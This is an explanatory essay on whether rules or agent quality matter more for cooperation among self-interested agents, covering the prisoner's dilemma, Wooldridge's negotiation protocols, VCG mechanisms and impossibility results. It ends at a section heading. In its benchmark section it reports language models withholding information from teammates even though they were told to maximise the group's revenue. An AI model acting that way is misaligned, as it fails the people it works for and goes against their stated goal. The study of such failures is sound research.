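# Institutional design and agent quality: what makes self-interested agents cooperate

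## What is being compared when rules are set against agents?

Institutional design is the choice of the rules under which people or programs deal with one another. It matters most where the participants want different things, such as firms in one market, herders on one pasture, or software assistants competing for the same appointments for different owners. Someone who wants such a group to do well can work on the rules or on the participants. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, similarly distinguishes designing the society in which agents meet from designing an agent. A recurring claim in economics and in multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies programs acting alongside other programs, is that the rules matter more. This claim is hard to test as stated because "the rules" and "the quality of the participants" each cover several different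 things.

An agent is a person or program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. Drivers are agents, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses driving to introduce many of the same ideas. A self-interested agent acts to raise its own payoff and gives no weight to the payoffs of others, like a driver who blocks a junction to gain one place in the queue. Textbooks often use the term more widely. In *Introduction to Noncooperative Game Theory* (2012), a chapter of the textbook *Multiagent Systems*, self-interested agents need not want to harm each other, or even care only about themselves. The UBC lecture *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory* defines such an agent as one that has its own description of the states of the world it likes and acts on that description, which would include a devoted charity worker. The narrower meaning suits this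 question better because the hard case is cooperation among agents that care nothing for each other.

An institution is the set of rules under which agents interact, with whatever enforces them. The traffic code, with its police and courts, is one. The economist Douglass North counted informal constraints as well as formal rules: for North (1991), in *Institutions*, customs, taboos and codes of conduct belong beside constitutions and property rights. The word therefore takes in mechanisms, norms and protocols. A mechanism turns agents' actions or reports into outcomes and payments, as a congestion charge turns a drive into the city centre into a fee. A norm is a standard of permitted or required behaviour that an agent is able to break; taking turns where two lanes merge is a norm, and some drivers push in. A protocol is the public rules of an exchange, which fix who may send which message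 or make which move, and when. At a four-way stop, the car that arrived first goes first. (One arrangement can be several of these at once. A driver can ignore the order at a four-way stop, so it is a norm too.)

All of these are external to the agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Infrastructure*, a unit of an online course, treats norms, reputation and punishment as infrastructure, not as properties of individuals. The boundary is not always clear. A driver who lets others merge because she fears being honked at is responding to enforcement, but if she would do it unobserved, the norm has become part of what she wants and therefore a property of the agent.

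### The prisoner's dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by defecting, yet all are better off if all cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects in separate cells can each stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of the suspects.

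*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models in such games, uses the following payoffs. The first number in each cell is Ann's and the second is Ben's.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

One way to read the numbers is that both players start with 1, and cooperating takes 1 from the cooperator and gives the other player 2. If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. She does better by defecting either way, so she doesn't need to guess what Ben will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Ben is in the same position, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have preferred the 2 from mutual cooperation.

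A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. Nor is either outcome in which only one player cooperates, because the cooperator can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because a player who switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0.

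Social welfare is the sum of all agents' payoffs. It is 4 under mutual cooperation, 3 when only one player defects and 2 under mutual defection, so mutual defection, the only equilibrium, has the lowest welfare. Its efficiency, which is its welfare as a share of the highest possible, is 50%. The Cooperative AI Foundation also lists egalitarian welfare, the payoff of the worst-off agent, which reflects how payoffs are distributed in a way the sum does not. By that measure, the outcome where only one player defects (0) is worse than mutual defection (1).

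Rules can change the payoffs in this table without changing the players. In one of the foundation's exercises, two prisoners come from a criminal community with a strong norm against confessing. If the community's punishment lowers a confessor's payoff by 2, confessing yields 1 instead of 3 against a silent partner, and −1 instead of 1 against a partner who also confesses. Silence still yields 2 and 0 in those cases, so it becomes the dominant choice for prisoners who are exactly as selfish as before. Any certain penalty above 1 has this effect. North describes effective institutions in general as raising the benefits of cooperative solutions or the costs of defection. Repeated play, mediators and contracts are other ways out of the dilemma.

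### Capability and disposition

Agent quality covers capability, which is how well an agent reasons and carries out its aims, and disposition, which is what the agent wants, in particular how much weight it gives to others' payoffs. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, greater capability does not lead a self-interested agent to cooperate, but giving enough weight to the other player's payoff can.

Even with more time, a better memory or a sharper mind, Ann would still do better by defecting, because 3 is more than 2 and 1 is more than 0. Knowing more about Ben would not help her either, since the argument requires only that each player know his own payoffs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Consistent with this, Tewolde and colleagues found that all the language models they tested, large and small, with and without extended reasoning, defected in the unmodified one-shot games.

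In some games, greater capability leaves the players worse off. *CoopEval* includes a small version of the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5 and the player with the lower price earns a bonus at the other's expense. If both name $5, each gets $5. But naming $4 never does worse than naming $5 and sometimes does better, so a careful player rules out $5. The same reasoning then rules out $4 and $3. Two players who stop after the first step name $4 and earn $4 each, while two who reason to the end name $2 and earn $2 each.

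Disposition, unlike rules, changes how much weight an agent gives the other's payoff. Suppose each agent values its own payoff plus *w* times the other's, where *w* is 0 for a self-interested agent and positive for a prosocial one. Cooperating lowers Ann's payoff by 1 and raises Ben's by 2, so whatever Ben does, she prefers to cooperate when 2*w* is greater than 1, or *w* is above one half. If both agents pass that threshold, cooperation is the dominant choice for each and the dilemma is gone. An agent with a *w* of 0.3 is prosocial but still defects. If only Ann passes the threshold, she cooperates and Ben defects, which gives her a payoff of 0 and him a payoff of 3.

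*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses the threshold to measure how severe a dilemma is. Agents agree to exchange a fixed proportion of their rewards, and the self-interest level is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while the exchange still resolves the dilemma. For the matrix above, it is two thirds. The exchange is a rule, since the agents agree to it, but it has the same mathematical effect as a change in disposition. An agent that keeps two thirds of its reward and passes on one third gives the other's payoff half the weight of its own.

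Unselfishness leads to cooperation here only if each player gives weight to the other's goals. The Stanford entry notes that the payoffs need not stand for self-interest. Two campaigners devoted to different causes can face exactly this matrix, with each number measuring progress for a cause.

Ability and willingness to cooperate are easy to confuse in real agents, because an agent lacking either one can produce the same score. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reports that Mistral NeMo 12B never achieved team success, but only 7.4% of its messages were in a valid format, so its score reflects a failure to follow the protocol and is not evidence about its willingness to cooperate. For two other models, a larger token allowance sharply raised the share of valid messages, but team success stayed at zero.

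*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) uses experiments to separate the causes of failed cooperation. Its agents were instructed to maximise the group's revenue and could share information without any loss to themselves. Several widely used models performed close to the optimum when sharing was automated, but withheld information when sharing was left to them. Explicit protocols helped the models that lacked competence, and small bonuses for sending information helped those that withheld it. Both remedies change the rules, but each addresses a different fault in the agent.

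### Three forms of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that under the right rules any agents cooperate. To test it, an experimenter keeps a promising rule fixed and varies the agents as widely as possible, including poor reasoners and hostile ones. The experimenter also needs a run without the rule, to show that the rule caused the cooperation. The claim is ambiguous about whether one rule must work for every agent. For example, the criminal community's penalty of 2 keeps selfish prisoners silent, but a spiteful prisoner, with a *w* of −1, counts the partner's loss of 2 as a gain and still confesses. Deterring him takes a penalty above 3, and no penalty deters an agent that acts at random. An easy way to make the strong form true is to forbid defection outright or to pay for cooperation with outside money. Tewolde and colleagues rule out both, because their mechanisms leave every original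 action available and create no extra payoff.

A more modest, comparative claim is that feasible changes to the rules affect outcomes more than feasible changes to the agents. Testing it requires two measurements, one that varies the rules with the agents fixed and one that varies the agents with the rules fixed. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) makes a claim of this type. With the same agents, model and tasks, the best of four coordination protocols beat the worst by 44% in solution quality, an effect the paper considers at least as large as that of model choice. Because the outcome is solution quality, the result bears more on coordination than on conflicting interests. In any such comparison, the size of each effect also depends on which rules and agents the experimenter includes. Rules will look important if the protocols include a terrible one and the models are similar.

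It is hard to say which changes to the rules or the agents are feasible. Enforcement takes resources, as North stresses, and mechanism design, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's account, assumes a designer with enough control over the environment to set the rules. Prompting or training language models to be prosocial depends on users and developers who are willing to do it.

The conditional form replaces the general ranking with the claim that whether rules or agents matter more depends on what is failing. Han (2026) argues for this version in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* and writes performance as a function Y(e, I, m) of the problem e, the institution I and the reasoner's capability m. A capability intervention changes m and holds I fixed; an institutional intervention does the reverse. Evidence for the conditional form has to come from experiments that vary both I and m in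 several settings with different known faults.

### Why a ranking can be undefined

A crossed experiment tries every rule with every agent. The smallest has two rules and two agents, which makes four cells. The numbers in this invented example are efficiencies in per cent.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 30 | 40 |
| Rule B | 70 | 20 |

A designer who starts with rule A and agent X gains 40 points by changing the rule and 10 by changing the agent, and will correctly conclude that rules matter more in that situation. Another designer, who starts with rule B and agent Y, gains 20 points by changing the rule and 50 by changing the agent, and will correctly conclude that agents matter more in hers.

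If the effects simply added up, the last cell would be 30 + 40 + 10 = 80, and every designer would find that changing the rule added 40 points and changing the agent added 10. The interaction effect is the part of a result that depends on the combination of rule and agent rather than on either alone. Here, changing the rule from A to B adds 40 points with agent X but takes away 20 with agent Y, an interaction of −60. Averaging the effects does not make the ranking valid. The average effect of changing the rule is +10 and that of replacing X with Y is −20, which appears to put agents ahead, but no designer in the table would see either of these average effects.

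An experiment that fills only some of the cells can miss this. Han uses a crossover, which compares a weaker reasoner under the better rule with a stronger reasoner without it. If X is the weaker agent, the comparison is 70 against 40, a clear win for the rule, but it leaves out the 20 in the remaining cell. Han therefore also varies rules and reasoners separately, and adds a control that keeps the workflow but breaks the signal the rule relies on. For example, if the rule uses public credentials to route questions to experts, the control degrades the credentials. The advantage can be credited to the rule only if it shrinks when the signal is broken.

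Large interactions between rules and agents also occur in real experiments. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) tested four language models under each of five sets of market rules, keeping the traders' values, costs and payoff instructions the same. In a call market, where traders submit sealed offers and a clearing rule matches them, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 100.0% efficiency and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 63.8%. In a continuous double auction, where traders arrive one at a time and accept a standing offer, post a new one or pass, Gemini fell to 35.2% and Sonnet rose to 81.4%. The best and worst rules differed by about 32 points when averaged over models, and the best and worst models differed by about 24 points when averaged over rules. These averages suggest that rules mattered slightly more, but they hide the fact that the same change of rule lowered Gemini's efficiency by about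 65 points and raised Sonnet's by about 18. The market was small, with one set of values and costs, and swapping models changes both capability and disposition, so it is unclear from this experiment which of the two interacted with the rules.

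## What does Wooldridge's work say about self-interested agents?

Wooldridge's field began with agents that had no conflicting interests. Until the mid-1980s, researchers in what was then called distributed artificial intelligence mostly studied programs that one team had built to solve one problem. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) defined distributed problem solving as cooperation among separate sources of knowledge, none of which has enough information to solve the whole problem alone. The hard part was matching tasks to idle machines, and Smith's solution resembled a call for tenders.

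In a contract net, a machine with a task to hand out becomes the task's manager and announces it to the others. The announcement describes the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain and the deadline. Eligible machines rank the announcements they receive and bid on the most attractive. The manager then ranks the bids and awards the contract, and the winner can split the task and announce the parts as new tasks. In Smith's example, a network of sensors maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Node 25, which can process signals but has no sensors, announces a task for nodes with sensors in area A. Node 42 bids by giving its position and listing three sensors, and node 25 awards it a contract to supply data from two of them.

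A manager prefers sensors spread across its area and a sensor node prefers the nearest manager, but both preferences serve the same traffic map. Node 42 is not paid, and it describes its sensors truthfully because its designer had no reason to make it lie. If rival companies owned the nodes, some might claim sensors they lacked or leave the work to others, and nothing in the exchange of messages would stop them.

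In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) used the term "benevolent agent assumption" for the assumption that agents have identical or non-conflicting goals, so they share data and carry out tasks on request. They argued that it excludes many useful cases. For example, an automated secretary that arranges a meeting with another person's secretary has to represent its own owner's wishes, even though both owners want the meeting to happen.

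Their model lets agents make binding promises. Each agent lists the joint outcomes it would accept. If any outcomes appear on every list, a fair arbiter picks one of them and the agents have to carry it out. In the prisoner's dilemma above, Ann would list mutual cooperation, worth 2 to her, and the outcome in which only Ben cooperates, worth 3. Ben would list mutual cooperation and the outcome in which only Ann cooperates. The lists share only mutual cooperation, so both must cooperate. If Ann removed it from her list in the hope of getting 3, there would be no deal and she would get 1. The agents cooperate because their promises are binding, so someone has to enforce them.

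Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin developed this approach in the book *Rules of Encounter* (1994). They imagined designers from different companies or countries meeting to agree on standards for how their machines would interact. Each designer would still build a machine to serve its owner. According to *Reaching Agreements*, a lecture that accompanies Wooldridge's textbook, such machines will not act benevolently unless it is in their interest, but the right rules can influence the strategies that designers build into them.

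### Agent design, society design and the choice of a protocol

Wooldridge's textbook, *An Introduction to MultiAgent Systems*, has editions from 2002 and 2009, according to Academia Europaea's *Michael Wooldridge*. Wooldridge sets out two problems in *Introduction*, the slides for its first chapter. The first, agent design, is how to build agents that can carry out delegated tasks on their own. The second, society design, is how to build agents that can cooperate, coordinate and negotiate with others, particularly when there is no reason to assume that the others share their goals.

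Wooldridge does not rank the two problems there. He words even society design as a question about how to build agents, so it includes their skill in negotiation. This is not enough to credit him with the claim that rules matter more than participants. His work does supply premises for that claim: agents acting for different owners may have different goals, and they can still reach mutually beneficial agreements if they have a suitable way to negotiate.

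In *Bargaining*, the slides for a later chapter, Wooldridge divides a negotiation into four components: the set of possible proposals, a protocol, a strategy for each agent, and a rule that determines when the agents have a deal and what it is. The protocol is public and binds everyone, but each agent or its owner chooses a private strategy for acting within it. The institution's designer therefore controls the protocol but not the strategies.

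*Reaching Agreements* names seven desirable properties of a protocol:

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed success | The agents are certain to reach an agreement eventually. |
| Maximum social welfare | The agreement gives the highest possible sum of payoffs. |
| Pareto efficiency | No other outcome would make one agent better off without making another worse off. |
| Individual rationality | No agent does worse by taking part than by staying out. |
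| Stability | No agent gains by departing alone from the intended strategy. |
| Simplicity | Taking part requires little computation and communication. |
| Distribution | The agents need no central decision-maker. |

Several of these depend on what the agents do as well as on the protocol, as the textbook's main example of a negotiation shows.

### The monotonic concession protocol

Two neighbours, Ann and Ben, each drive their children to school and could save time by sharing the trips. Wooldridge repeats this car pool example from *Rules of Encounter* in his slides; the numbers here are invented. There are four possible deals, and each neighbour cares only about the minutes saved each morning. Without a deal, both drive as before and save no time.

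| Deal | Ann saves | Ben saves | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 1 | 13 | 12 |
| Q | 9 | 3 | 12 | 27 |
| R | 6 | 5 | 11 | 30 |
| S | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |

*Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describes a version of the monotonic concession protocol in which two agents negotiate in rounds. In each round, both agents make a proposal at the same time. From the second round on, each agent either repeats its last proposal or concedes by proposing a deal that the other agent likes better than the last one. They agree as soon as one finds the other's proposal at least as good as its own. If neither concedes in a round, the talks fail.

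These rules leave open who should concede and by how much. The Zeuthen strategy, which goes back to the economist Frederik Zeuthen, answers both questions with a measure of each agent's willingness to risk a breakdown:

*Z*ᵢ = [*u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*x*ⱼ)] / *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)

Here *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) is what agent *i* gets from its own proposal and *u*ᵢ(*x*ⱼ) is what it gets from the other agent's. The top of the fraction is the loss from giving in, and the bottom is the loss from a breakdown. Suppose Ann proposes P and Ben proposes S. Ann would lose 9 of her 12 minutes by giving in, so her value is 0.75. The game theorist John Harsanyi justified the formula by comparing a certain gain with a gamble. Ann can have 3 minutes for certain, or hold out for 12 and risk getting nothing. Holding out gives her more on average if the chance that Ben refuses is below 75%.

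An agent using the strategy first proposes the deal it likes best. Whenever its value is lower than or equal to the other agent's, it concedes just enough to make the other agent's value the lower one. If both neighbours use the strategy, the talks go as follows.

| Round | Ann proposes | Ben proposes | Ann's value | Ben's value | Who concedes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | S | 0.75 | 0.83 | Ann |
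| 2 | Q | S | 0.67 | 0.50 | Ben |
| 3 | Q | R | 0.33 | 0.40 | Ann |
| 4 | R | R | – | – | Agreement |

They settle on R, which has the highest product of the four. Rearranging the formula shows that an agent has the lower value exactly when its proposal has the lower product, so that agent always concedes and the final deal maximises the product. In round 1, for instance, P's product is 12 and S's is 18, so Ann concedes. The final deal must also be Pareto efficient, since a deal that helped one neighbour without hurting the other would have a higher product. But it need not maximise social welfare. Here R saves 11 minutes in total, while P would save 13.

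The same protocol can produce much worse results. If Ann repeats P and Ben repeats S, the talks fail in the second round and neither saves any time. If Ann repeats P while Ben concedes one step each round, they end at P, where Ann saves 12 minutes and Ben saves 1. The protocol alone ensures that the talks end, because a finite set of deals allows only finitely many concessions. It also ensures individual rationality, because the set contains no deal that leaves either side worse off than before. But whether they reach an agreement, and whether it has the highest product, depends on their strategies.

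Designers therefore want to know whether selfish agents will adopt the Zeuthen strategy. In *Bargaining*, Wooldridge argues that two agents using it are in a Nash equilibrium, so programmers could publish their agents' strategies without fear that a rival would exploit them. In the car pool, for example, Ann can't exploit Ben's use of the strategy by refusing to move from P in round 2. His value is higher, so he waits too, and she gets nothing.

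Endriss calls the strategy only "almost" stable because an agent can gain by deviating from it at the last step. Suppose there are just two deals, one worth 6 to Ann and 4 to Ben and the other worth 4 to Ann and 6 to Ben. If each proposes the deal it prefers, both values are one third, so both should concede, and a coin toss then chooses the deal. Each expects 5. But if Ann knows that Ben will concede, she can refuse to concede and get 6. If both refuse, both get 0. An extended version of the strategy, in which each agent randomises at this point, is stable but less efficient. With these numbers, each concedes with probability 0.8, so the talks break down 4% of the time and each agent's expected payoff falls from 5 to 4.8.

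Rosenschein and Zlotkin found a protocol that needs no such sacrifice. In their one-step protocol, each agent makes a single proposal and the proposal with the higher product wins, with a coin toss for ties. An agent can do no better than propose its favourite among the deals with the highest product. In the car pool, both neighbours would propose R, and Ann could not gain by proposing P because R would beat it. The protocol also gives better results when agents use poor strategies. Two stubborn neighbours who propose P and S now get S, which saves them 3 and 6 minutes instead of nothing. In the lecture *Bilateral Negotiation* (2006), which presents both protocols, Endriss asks why anyone should accept the one-step protocol, and the older monotonic protocol does look more like ordinary bargaining. Both protocols assume that the agents know each other's payoffs, which is often unrealistic.

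### Lies about tasks and the division of gains

A protocol that works when the facts are known can still reward lying about them. In another of Endriss's examples, two postal workers, Ann and Ben, each have letters for the same two addresses, which lie in different directions from the post office, one at a distance of 2 and the other at a distance of 1. A round trip to both covers a distance of 6. If they split the addresses, whoever takes the far one saves 2 and whoever takes the near one saves 4, so each expects to save 3 if they decide by coin toss. But if Ben hides his letter for the near address, he appears to need to visit only the far one. The only deal with the highest product of apparent savings then sends Ann to the far address and Ben to the near one, where he can also deliver the hidden letter. He saves 4 and she saves 2.

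The temptation disappears if the workers instead draw lots for who makes the entire round, with the odds chosen to maximise the product of their expected savings. When both are honest, each has an even chance of making the round and expects to save 3. If Ben hides the letter, Ann makes the round two times in three, but Ben has to deliver the hidden letter himself, which lowers his expected saving to about 2.67.

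*Reaching Agreements* includes a general theorem that, under such all-or-nothing deals, no agent has an incentive to hide a task wherever doing two sets of tasks together never takes more work than doing them separately. Other lies are harder to prevent. An agent can gain by claiming a letter that does not exist, unless the penalty for being caught is large enough. An agent that can produce the invented task on demand is harder to catch and may still gain. Ruling out that lie requires a stronger condition on the work that tasks involve, one that holds for database queries but not for postal deliveries in general. Designing rules that make honest reports worthwhile is also central to auctions, where economists have taken it much further.

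Rules also affect who receives the gains. Wooldridge shows this with a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which two agents take turns proposing how to divide a pie and both prefer any agreement to none. If there is only one round, the first agent can demand the whole pie. With two rounds, the second agent can reject the first offer and then demand everything. With no limit on rounds, the division depends on how patient the agents are. If the pie loses 10% of its value to both agents with each round of delay, the first agent gets about 53%. If it instead loses 50% a round for the first agent and still 10% for the second, the first agent's share drops to 18%. Patience is part of an agent's disposition, so the rules and the agents jointly determine the result.

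### Incentives for agents with fixed goals

In negotiation, agents choose a deal together, but Wooldridge's later work includes cases where each agent acts separately and an outside designer tries to steer the result. *Designing Incentives for Boolean Games* (2011), by Ulle Endriss, Sarit Kraus, Jérôme Lang and Wooldridge, studies how a designer can do this with taxes. In a Boolean game, each agent controls some true-or-false choices and has a goal that is either met or not, depending on its own and other agents' choices. Choices also have costs, but an agent considers them only when deciding between options that do equally well by its goal. The designer taxes particular choices so that the agents' equilibrium choices satisfy the designer's own objective.

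Suppose a factory can finish a job by running a machine by day at a cost of 1 or by night at a cost of 3. If its goal is simply to finish the job, it runs the machine by day, and a designer who wants quiet days can make it switch to nights by taxing daytime running by more than 2. But if its goal is to run the machine by day, no tax will make it switch, because cost never outweighs the goal. The designer's power over an agent in this model therefore depends on whether the agent has more than one way to achieve its goal.

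Wooldridge, Julian Gutierrez and colleagues developed a related method in *Rational Verification* (2016). It checks whether a system has some property, such as never reaching a deadlock, when the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Traditional verification checks every possible run, including many that no self-interested agent would have reason to bring about. With the new method, a designer can check whether the property holds in at least one equilibrium or in all of them. If two programs share a printer and both get to print in one equilibrium but not in another, the protocol permits a good result without ensuring it. The computation can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem when the agents' goals are written in a standard logic of time.

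When the equilibria are bad, a designer can try to change them. In *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (2019), Gutierrez, Muhammad Najib, Giuseppe Perelli and Wooldridge study agents that act simultaneously, step after step, and seek the highest average payoff over the long run. The designer has a limited budget for extra payments and wants the desired property to hold in some equilibrium, or in every one. The agents still seek only their own payoff, so this is a clear case of changing the institution and leaving disposition alone. It does rely on capability, however, because the predictions hold only if the agents find and play equilibrium strategies. (Wooldridge has also worked on norms and compliance with them.)

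In the abstract of his keynote at AAMAS 2026, the field's main conference, *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, Wooldridge (2026) recalls that the original metaphor for multi-agent systems was a team of experts who together solve a problem that none of them could solve alone. He argues that large language models have given this idea new life, and he asks what lessons three decades of research hold for language-model agents, without listing any. His example of a promising application is DeepMind's co-Scientist, which he describes as structured exactly as researchers envisaged decades ago. Co-Scientist is a system for solving problems together, so it is closer to Smith's contract net than to a negotiation between agents with rival owners.

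## How can rules make self-interest serve the group?

The neighbours in the car pool example knew how many minutes each deal would save the other. More often, only the agent knows what an outcome is worth to it, and it may lie to a designer who asks. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which selfish agents with private information still produce a good result. The designer starts with the desired result and looks for a game whose equilibrium produces it.

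In the standard model, each agent has a private value for each possible outcome and reports its values to the designer, truthfully or not. An outcome rule uses the reports to choose an outcome, and a payment rule uses them to set each agent's payment. An agent's payoff is its true value for the outcome minus its payment. The designer chooses both rules but can't see the agents' values or change what they want.

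Suppose three delivery drivers want a warehouse's one open loading slot, which is worth 10 to Ann, 7 to Ben and 4 to Cara. If the warehouse gives the slot free to whoever claims to value it most, all three will greatly exaggerate. If it sells the slot to the highest bidder at the price they bid, Ann will bid less than 10, because she would gain nothing by winning at 10. How much less depends on what she expects Ben to bid, and if she guesses too low, Ben gets the slot even though it is worth more to her.

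### The second-price auction

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analysed an auction that removes the need to guess. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three drivers bid honestly, Ann wins, pays 7 and gains 3. Her bid determines whether she wins, but not what she pays.

Honest bidding is a dominant strategy in this auction, meaning that no different bid does better, whatever the others bid. To prove this, let *v* be a bidder's value and *m* the highest bid among the others. The bidder gets *v* − *m* by winning and 0 by losing.

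- If *v* is above *m*, an honest bid wins and gives a gain of *v* − *m*. Any other bid above *m* gives the same gain, and a bid below *m* loses it.
- If *v* is below *m*, an honest bid loses and gives 0. Any other bid below *m* also gives 0, and a bid above *m* wins at a price higher than the slot is worth.
- If *v* equals *m*, winning and losing both give 0, so the bid makes no difference.

Ben, who values the slot at 7, can change the result only by outbidding Ann's 10, and he would then pay 10. Economists call a mechanism strategy-proof if honest reporting is a dominant strategy for every agent, which is a strong form of incentive compatibility. The auction also maximises social welfare if the warehouse's revenue counts. Ann gains 3 and the warehouse gains 7, which add up to her full value of 10.

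### Paying for the loss caused to others

Ann's payment of 7 equals the loss she causes, since Ben would have had the slot without her. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended this idea to other decisions. The resulting Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, or VCG, chooses the outcome with the highest sum of reported values and charges each agent as follows:

payment = (highest total value the others could have without this agent) − (total value the others have in the chosen outcome)

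Suppose the warehouse has a morning slot and an afternoon slot, and each driver can use only one.

| | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 |
| Ben | 7 | 5 |
| Cara | 4 | 3 |

The best assignment gives Ann the morning and Ben the afternoon, for a total of 15. Without Ann, Ben would have the morning and Cara the afternoon, for a total of 10. Because of Ann, Ben loses 2 by moving to the afternoon, and Cara loses 3 by getting nothing. Ann therefore pays 5, which leaves her a net gain of 5. Ben only keeps Cara out of the afternoon, so he pays 3 and has a net gain of 2. If Ann pretended not to want the morning, she could have the afternoon for 3, but her net gain would be only 3.

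Honesty is a dominant strategy under VCG in general. An agent's payoff is its own value plus the others' reported values in the chosen outcome, minus a term that its report can't affect. If it reports honestly, the rule chooses the outcome that maximises that sum. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann cooperated only if she gave enough weight *w* to Ben's payoff. VCG payments give an agent with a *w* of 0 the same incentives as an agent with a *w* of 1, without changing what it wants.

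### The revelation principle

According to the revelation principle, if a mechanism achieves an outcome in equilibrium, another mechanism can achieve the same outcome by asking agents for their private information, with honest answers as an equilibrium. A more elaborate procedure, with several rounds or coded messages, therefore can't achieve more than asking directly.

An auction in which the winner pays its own bid illustrates the proof. Suppose there are three bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum. In equilibrium, each bids two thirds of its value. Suppose instead that a broker asks each bidder for its value and bids two thirds of the answer. Lying to the broker has the same effect as changing the bid in the original auction, which gained a bidder nothing. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and the result is the same as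 before.

The revelation principle narrows the designer's search to mechanisms in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. If none of them achieves a goal, no mechanism does. But the principle does not guarantee that the honest equilibrium is the only one or that real agents will find it.

### Impossibility results

VCG relies on payments, but many collective decisions have to be made without them. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if a voting rule without payments can select any of three or more options, and voters may rank the options in any order, the rule is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins.

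Suppose nine people vote and the option with the most votes wins. Four favour A, three favour B, and two favour C with B as their second choice. A wins if everyone votes honestly, but C's supporters can make B win by voting for it. Other voting rules create such opportunities in other cases. A strategy-proof rule can't let the contest between A and B depend on where voters rank C, because a voter could then move C to change the result. But contests between pairs can form a cycle. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The theorem shows that this kind of difficulty affects every rule except dictatorship when there are at least three options. With only two, there is no third option to move, and majority voting is strategy-proof.

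Payments have limits too, as Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 for trade between two parties. Suppose Ann owns a trailer that is worth 5 to her and 8 to Ben, and neither knows the other's value. Trade would create a gain of 3, but Ben wants to understate his value and Ann wants to overstate hers. Under VCG, Ben pays 5 and Ann receives 8. Both are honest because neither can affect their own price. But each receives the entire gain of 3, so someone else has to supply the difference between what Ben pays and what Ann receives.

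Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when the ranges of possible values overlap, no mechanism can always bring about every worthwhile trade while also making honesty an equilibrium, keeping participation voluntary and needing no subsidy. Such a mechanism would have to give each side enough to make honesty worthwhile, and on average the two amounts together exceed the gain from trade. A fixed price of 6 that each side can accept or refuse needs no subsidy and rewards honesty, but it prevents a sale if Ben's value is 5.8. The loss shrinks as the number of traders grows, so it is smaller in double auctions, where many buyers and sellers make offers.

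VCG also fails to balance its budget in larger groups. In the auction for one slot, Ann pays 7 to the warehouse. If the three drivers instead owned the slot jointly and divided her payment equally, Ben could raise his bid from 7 to 9 and increase his share from 2.33 to 3, so bidding honestly would no longer be his best choice. A partial refund avoids this by giving each driver a third of the second-highest bid among the other two. The refunds add up to 5, and no driver can affect their own refund, but the remaining 2 of Ann's payment must leave the group.

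Other decisions produce a deficit. Suppose a ramp costs the town 12 and is worth 10 to Ann, 7 to Ben and 4 to Cara. Their values add up to 21, so under VCG the town builds it. Ben and Cara's values add up to only 11, so the ramp would not be built without Ann, and she pays the difference of 1. It would still be built without Ben or without Cara, so they pay nothing, and the town collects 1 towards a cost of 12. In general, the surplus or deficit depends on everyone's reports, so whoever receives the surplus or covers the deficit gains a reason to misreport.

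### Collusion

Strategy-proof rules prevent an agent acting alone from gaining by lying, but agents can still gain by colluding. In the auction for one slot, Ann can pay Ben 1 to bid nothing, which lowers her price from 7 to 4. Ben has no reason to break his promise, because Ann still bids 10 and he could win only at a loss. This agreement is easier to keep under the second-price rule than in an auction where the winner pays her own bid. In that auction, Ann could profit from the deal only by bidding well below 7, and Ben could then outbid her.

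That deal takes money from the warehouse but still gives the slot to Ann. With two slots, collusion can also give them to the wrong people. Suppose Ann needs both slots, which together are worth 10 to her, while Ben wants one worth 4 and Cara wants one worth 3. If all are honest, Ann wins and pays 7. But if Ben and Cara each claim a value of 10, they win and pay nothing under VCG, because each claim alone matches Ann's and so neither bidder appears to cause any loss. Welfare falls from 10 to 7. A single bidder could do the same by registering under two names.

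Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, rules out such deals by assuming that the mechanism describes the entire interaction, so one agent can't send another money afterwards. When agents can make moves like that, they often have no dominant strategy.

### Rules for weaker reasoners

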